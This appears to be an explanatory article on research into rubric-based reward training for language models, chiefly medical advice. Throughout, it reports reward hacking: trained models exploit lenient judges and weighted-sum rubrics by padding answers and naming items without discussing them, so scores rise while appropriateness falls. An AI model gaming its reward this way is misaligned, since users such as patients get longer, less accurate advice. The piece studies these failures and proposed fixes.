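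*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a rubric for grading answers to a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. It has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233. An answer earns 10 points for listing concrete warning signs, 9 for not claiming a single certain diagnosis, and 7 for describing whiplash or muscle strain as common injuries. It also earns 8 points for repeating the patient's statement that the pain followed a car accident.

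A designer can read this list and spot the oddity, which nobody could do with the weights of a reward model. But most of the training rubrics in the experiments below come from RubricHub, a collection of automatically generated rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues trained on more than 12,000 medical prompts, each with its own rubric, and few designers would read that many rubrics.

### Adding up the points

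The usual reward is a weighted sum. A language model acts as judge and gives criterion i a score sᵢ of 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. With weights wᵢ, the reward is

R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ) / W,

where W is the sum of the positive weights. Criteria for things to avoid have negative weights, and the reward stays between 0 and 1.

Suppose a rubric for a medical emergency gives a weight of 3 to correctly judging how urgently the patient needs care (triage) and a weight of 1 to each of six easy points, such as a reminder to drink water. The last column shows what happens if the triage judgment and two of the easy points count only when an answer contains all three.

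| Answer | Every criterion counts separately | Decision and two easy points count only together |
|---|---|---|
| Right decision and those two easy points | 5/9 | 5/9 |
| All six easy points, no decision | 6/9 | 4/9 |
| Right decision and one of those two easy points | 4/9 | 0 |

The weighted sum ranks the answer without the decision first, and grouping reverses the order. A weight above 4 for the decision would also reverse it, but an answer that already contained the decision could still gain from the other easy points, whether or not they helped the patient. The last row shows a drawback of grouping, since an answer with the right decision scores zero because it lacks a reminder.

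Grouping also changes how much reward a model gains by improving. Suppose it makes the right decision 20 per cent of the time and each easy point 90 per cent of the time, independently. Under the sum, a small rise in the chance of the right decision increases the expected reward by 3/9 of that rise, and the same rise for an easy point increases it by 1/9. In the group, a criterion adds to the reward only when the others are also met. The fraction then becomes 5/9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.45, for the decision and 5/9 × 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.10, for each easy point in the group. It stays at 1/9 for each of the four easy points outside the group.

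### Judges that give too much credit

A rubric reward can fail even if the weights are sensible, and Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish two ways this happens. In verifier failure, the judge credits a criterion that the answer does not meet. In a rubric-design limitation, the criteria leave out something that matters, even though the judge applies them properly.

To study the first, they trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical and science rubrics with either a weak or a strong judge. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) on 83 per cent of medical criteria and 76 per cent of scientific ones. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92 per cent in both subjects. The panel was not used in training.

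Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria for which an answer had just started to earn credit. They measured what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Subject | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, most of the model's late progress in medicine was credit that the panel considered undeserved. Models two and four times the size showed a similar rise. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its gain.

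The wrongly credited criteria fell into three groups of similar size. Some had several parts, and the judge accepted an answer that covered only one. In others, the judge treated something as stated when the answer at most implied it. In the rest, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the specific claim. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but only about a seventh as often.

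The panel may also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how well its members agreed with medical and scientific experts on a different set of answers. On a scale that runs to 100, panel members scored between 79 and 81, and the strong training judge scored 80. Some of the 15 to 21 per cent may therefore be the panel's mistakes. Such mistakes are less able to explain the rise under the weak judge, since the same panel's judgments showed no such rise under the strong one.

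Asking three large models about every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a check that needs no judge. They show the model the rubric, have it write ten answers, and calculate how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. This gap narrows as the model learns to do unprompted what the rubric requires. In every run, the gap was narrowest within 100 training steps of the panel's highest score, whereas the weak judge's scores did not indicate when to stop training.

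### Criteria that leave something out

A better judge did not solve the second problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the untrained model with answers from the model trained on medical rubrics using the strong judge. The panel's models preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they saw the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent when they did not.

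On a scale from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The weighting of the rubrics may explain this pattern. In a sample of 500 rubrics, criteria that reward an answer for containing something held 90.2 per cent of the weight, while criteria that require the judge to verify a claim, or the answer to leave something out, held 8.6 per cent. It is harder to write the second kind than to list the facts an answer should mention, because nobody can foresee every way an answer might mislead or ramble.

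The judges without a rubric still had a prompt with instructions to count false claims and to mark a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. That is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but it means their preference partly reflects a second set of written criteria, which happened to cover what the rubric had left out. Mahmoud and colleagues also had the computing power for only one training run per setting, and they present the link between lopsided rubrics and worse answers as a correlation.

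### Higher coverage, worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of the problem to the weighted sum. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on medical rubrics and measured its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is its score on HealthBench's criteria for each conversation, the same kind of measure as the training reward. Appropriateness is its score on separate criteria, agreed by physicians, for whether the decision in the answer is right for the patient. Training with the weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. In a repeat of the experiment, most of the fall in appropriateness came in the first 50 of 300 steps.

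The trained model wrote about four times as much as the untrained one. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", it replied with 10,890 characters and met neither of the physicians' two criteria for that message. One criterion was to avoid an emergency referral so wordy that it could distract the user from seeking care.

A test of the reward before any training pointed to the same weakness. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and recorded the change in reward on a 100-point scale. They compared the weighted sum with a grouped version of the same criteria and with their own method, ProRubric.

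| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Same criteria in groups | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Say the same thing in other words | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, an answer could lose its most important advice, gain one bare medical term and score more than six points higher. Designers can run this test on any rubric with some extra judging. It also shows a limit of ProRubric, which still deducts only 2.2 points for deleting the key advice. One reason may be that an answer can't lose more credit in a group it already fails.

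ProRubric has a language model sort each list of criteria into two to five groups and rewrite each group as a short description. Each description ends with a condition that cancels all of the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. The 32 criteria for the car accident became four groups, one each for recognising the emergency, possible causes, tests to expect and clear communication. Trained this way, the model answered the message about the baby in half the length and met both criteria.

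The researchers also changed other parts of the training to see what made the difference. Each trained result is an average of three runs.

| Training of the four-billion-parameter model | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, answers 42% shorter | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria given triple weight | 32.0 | 25.3 |
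| Weighted sum, plus one criterion about staying in scope | 33.7 | 34.2 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Judge reads the whole list and gives one score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric, plus the criterion about staying in scope | 35.3 | 43.1 |

Shorter answers and heavier weights for critical criteria barely improved appropriateness, while grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss. But a judge that read the whole list and gave one overall score did as well as ProRubric, so strict joint criteria were not essential in medicine. The improvement came from removing the separate reward for each criterion.

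The row about staying in scope complicates the researchers' disagreement with Mahmoud and colleagues, who blame rubrics for what they omit. Adding one criterion, which requires an answer to address the question, keep to it and suit the person asking, recovered nearly as much as grouping did, and the two changes together did better than either alone. Both explanations therefore seem partly right. The researchers do not count the extra criterion as part of ProRubric because it closely resembles what the physicians' criteria check. Its score also seems to depend more on length than on errors, since the training judge was hardly more likely to mark the criterion unmet after an edit removed the answer's key sentence.

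After training with ProRubric, the model still scored well below the untrained model on appropriateness. ProRubric still adds the scores from different groups, so extra material can earn reward, and the answers remained about three times as long as the untrained model's. An eight-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, scoring 29.5 with the weighted sum and 45.8 with ProRubric. A penalty for moving away from the reference policy could bring appropriateness close to its original level only when it was strong enough to prevent most of the learning.

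A simpler use of rubrics did better in medicine. RubricHub includes sample answers, each chosen for having the highest rubric score among six candidates, and the researchers trained the four-billion-parameter model to imitate them. Its appropriateness rose to 66.3, and its coverage matched ProRubric's. The rubric was used only to choose among existing answers, so the model could not search for answers that exploited it. But imitation also lowered scores on a medical exam by 5.7 points and, with the larger model, scores on a set of graduate-level science questions by 12.

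A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, graded the answers in these experiments rather than a clinician. On a separate set of medical judgements, the model agreed with physicians slightly less often than physicians agreed with one another.

### Writing, dialogue and science

The damage varied by subject. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also trained models for science, dialogue and writing, and had two language models compare their answers with the untrained model's without seeing a rubric. The first two columns of figures show how often each judge preferred the untrained model to the one trained with the weighted sum, excluding ties. The last two show the change in appropriateness, measured here by four general criteria, such as addressing the main request first and avoiding repetition.

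| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred untrained | GPT-5.6-luna preferred untrained | Appropriateness, weighted sum | Appropriateness, ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 66% | 94% | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | 1% | 90% | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | 24% | 45% | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | 0% | 1% | +16.0 | +24.3 |

On writing tasks, both judges almost always preferred the trained model, and appropriateness rose. Both also preferred it in dialogue, although for GPT-5.6-luna the margin was small and appropriateness fell. Rubric rewards can therefore improve answers even when the scores are combined in a plain weighted sum.

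The edit test explains part of this pattern. Naming an item without discussing it added 7.3 points in medicine, 2.4 in dialogue and 1.3 in writing. It added nothing in science, where the criteria require things like deriving a threshold energy, yet appropriateness still fell there. Correct, relevant material that no criterion required did raise scores in science, and it raised them even more in writing. The researchers do not know why writing improved.

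In science, the two judges reached opposite verdicts on the same answers. The trained model's answers were more complete but also more repetitive. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated the completeness as worth the extra length, and GPT-5.6-luna did not. For a literature review, a reader might well agree with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Whether the completeness is worth the length depends on what the reader wants the answer for, so no choice of formula can settle it.

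### Hiding some of the criteria

A rubric normally stays the same throughout training, so a model that finds a shortcut to meeting one criterion earns the same credit for it at every step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) remove a random share of the criteria from the reward at each step. They score all answers to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, which keeps the scores comparable.

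They trained models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the models' answers to separate test prompts. Without dropout, the eight-billion-parameter medical model's score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2 per cent at about step 240 and then declined, while its score from the training judge rose to 72 per cent.

Dropout barely changed the best scores but slowed the later decline. With about half the criteria removed, the average score from the stronger judge over steps 400 to 600 rose from 28.2 to 30.1 per cent in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 per cent in science. The share of criteria that only the training judge credited fell from 40 to 37 per cent in medicine and from 37 to 30 per cent in science. Removing 60 per cent of the criteria gave slightly worse results than removing none. Each figure comes from a single training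 run, but the direction was similar across most sizes and both subjects.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria all reward clear organisation and each has a 50 per cent chance of removal, all three are removed together only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried removing similar criteria as a group, which gave better results than removing them independently.

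Dropout mainly addresses verifier failure, because it makes a judge's recurring mistake a less reliable source of reward. It does not add a missing criterion or change which answer the rubric favours on average. In the triage example, the answer with six easy points leads by 6 to 5, and if dropout removes each criterion half the time, that answer still leads by 3 to 2.5 on average.

Yang and colleagues suggest that dropout works by adding noise. If two answers differ by d on a criterion of weight w, and dropout removes that criterion with probability f, the criterion adds f(1 − f)w²d² to the variance of their difference in points. Dropout should therefore slow learning most when an answer's advantage depends on one heavily weighted criterion. That criterion could reward a shortcut, but in the triage example it would be the decision itself, which adds 2.25 to the variance, while each of the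 four easy points that distinguish the answers adds 0.25. Yang and colleagues offer this argument as an intuition rather than an established mechanism.

### Credit for missing content

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) addresses the judge's mistakes more directly. In one case, a patient asked how often to have check-ups after a stent operation and whether this varied by region. The rubric required the model to ask where the patient lived. The model only said that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge still gave it credit.

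To find out how common this was, they took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a particular criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete the content the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0 per cent of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8 per cent. When GPT-5.5 deleted generic remarks instead, the judges gave credit in 93.1 and 95.0 per cent of cases, respectively. Removing the required content rather than generic remarks therefore lowered the rate for GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, by only 11 percentage points. The test assumes that GPT-5.5 deleted everything relevant, and any required content it missed would make the judges look worse than they are.

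Their system, MetaRubric, gives each criterion three scores between 0 and 1. They measure whether the answer satisfies the criterion, whether it contains the required information or action, and whether the evidence supports it. The criterion earns the lowest of the three:

ρ = min(satisfaction, coverage, support).

If the stent answer scored 1 for satisfaction but 0 for coverage, because it never asked the question, it would earn 0.

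Between stages of training, MetaRubric also gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the model often fails, and rewrites unclear criteria. It might change "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". The system accepts a new wording only if the judge agrees more closely with a panel of models on held-out answers and a separate review finds the meaning unchanged.

These changes mostly address verifier failure. Clearer wording also helps with rubric design, but the system can't add missing requirements because it isn't allowed to change a criterion's meaning. MetaRubric partly compensates for missing requirements with a general penalty, which can halve the reward of an answer that is irrelevant, incoherent or padded.

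Fan and Yoon compared MetaRubric with standard training on a fixed rubric, using three text models. Accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of yes, no or maybe questions about medical research, rose by 6.0, 6.8 and 20.4 percentage points. The rubrics for these questions contained the correct answer, so the task was closer to an automatic test than to open-ended advice. Gains on the open-ended benchmarks were 1.3 to 3.8 points. Other training algorithms achieved much of the improvement without MetaRubric. On PubMedQA, MetaRubric beat the best of them by 0.2 to 1.8 points, and with only one run per setting, differences that small could be chance.

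Training a fresh model on the final version of the rewritten rubric worked less well than training one on the original. Fan and Yoon tried this with a four-billion-parameter model, which scored 9.04 on the hardest HealthBench questions. A model trained in the standard way on the original rubric scored 10.56, and the model whose rubric had changed during training scored 13.02. By the end, the criteria and weights suited the mistakes of a model that had already learned the basics, and a model just starting training makes different mistakes.
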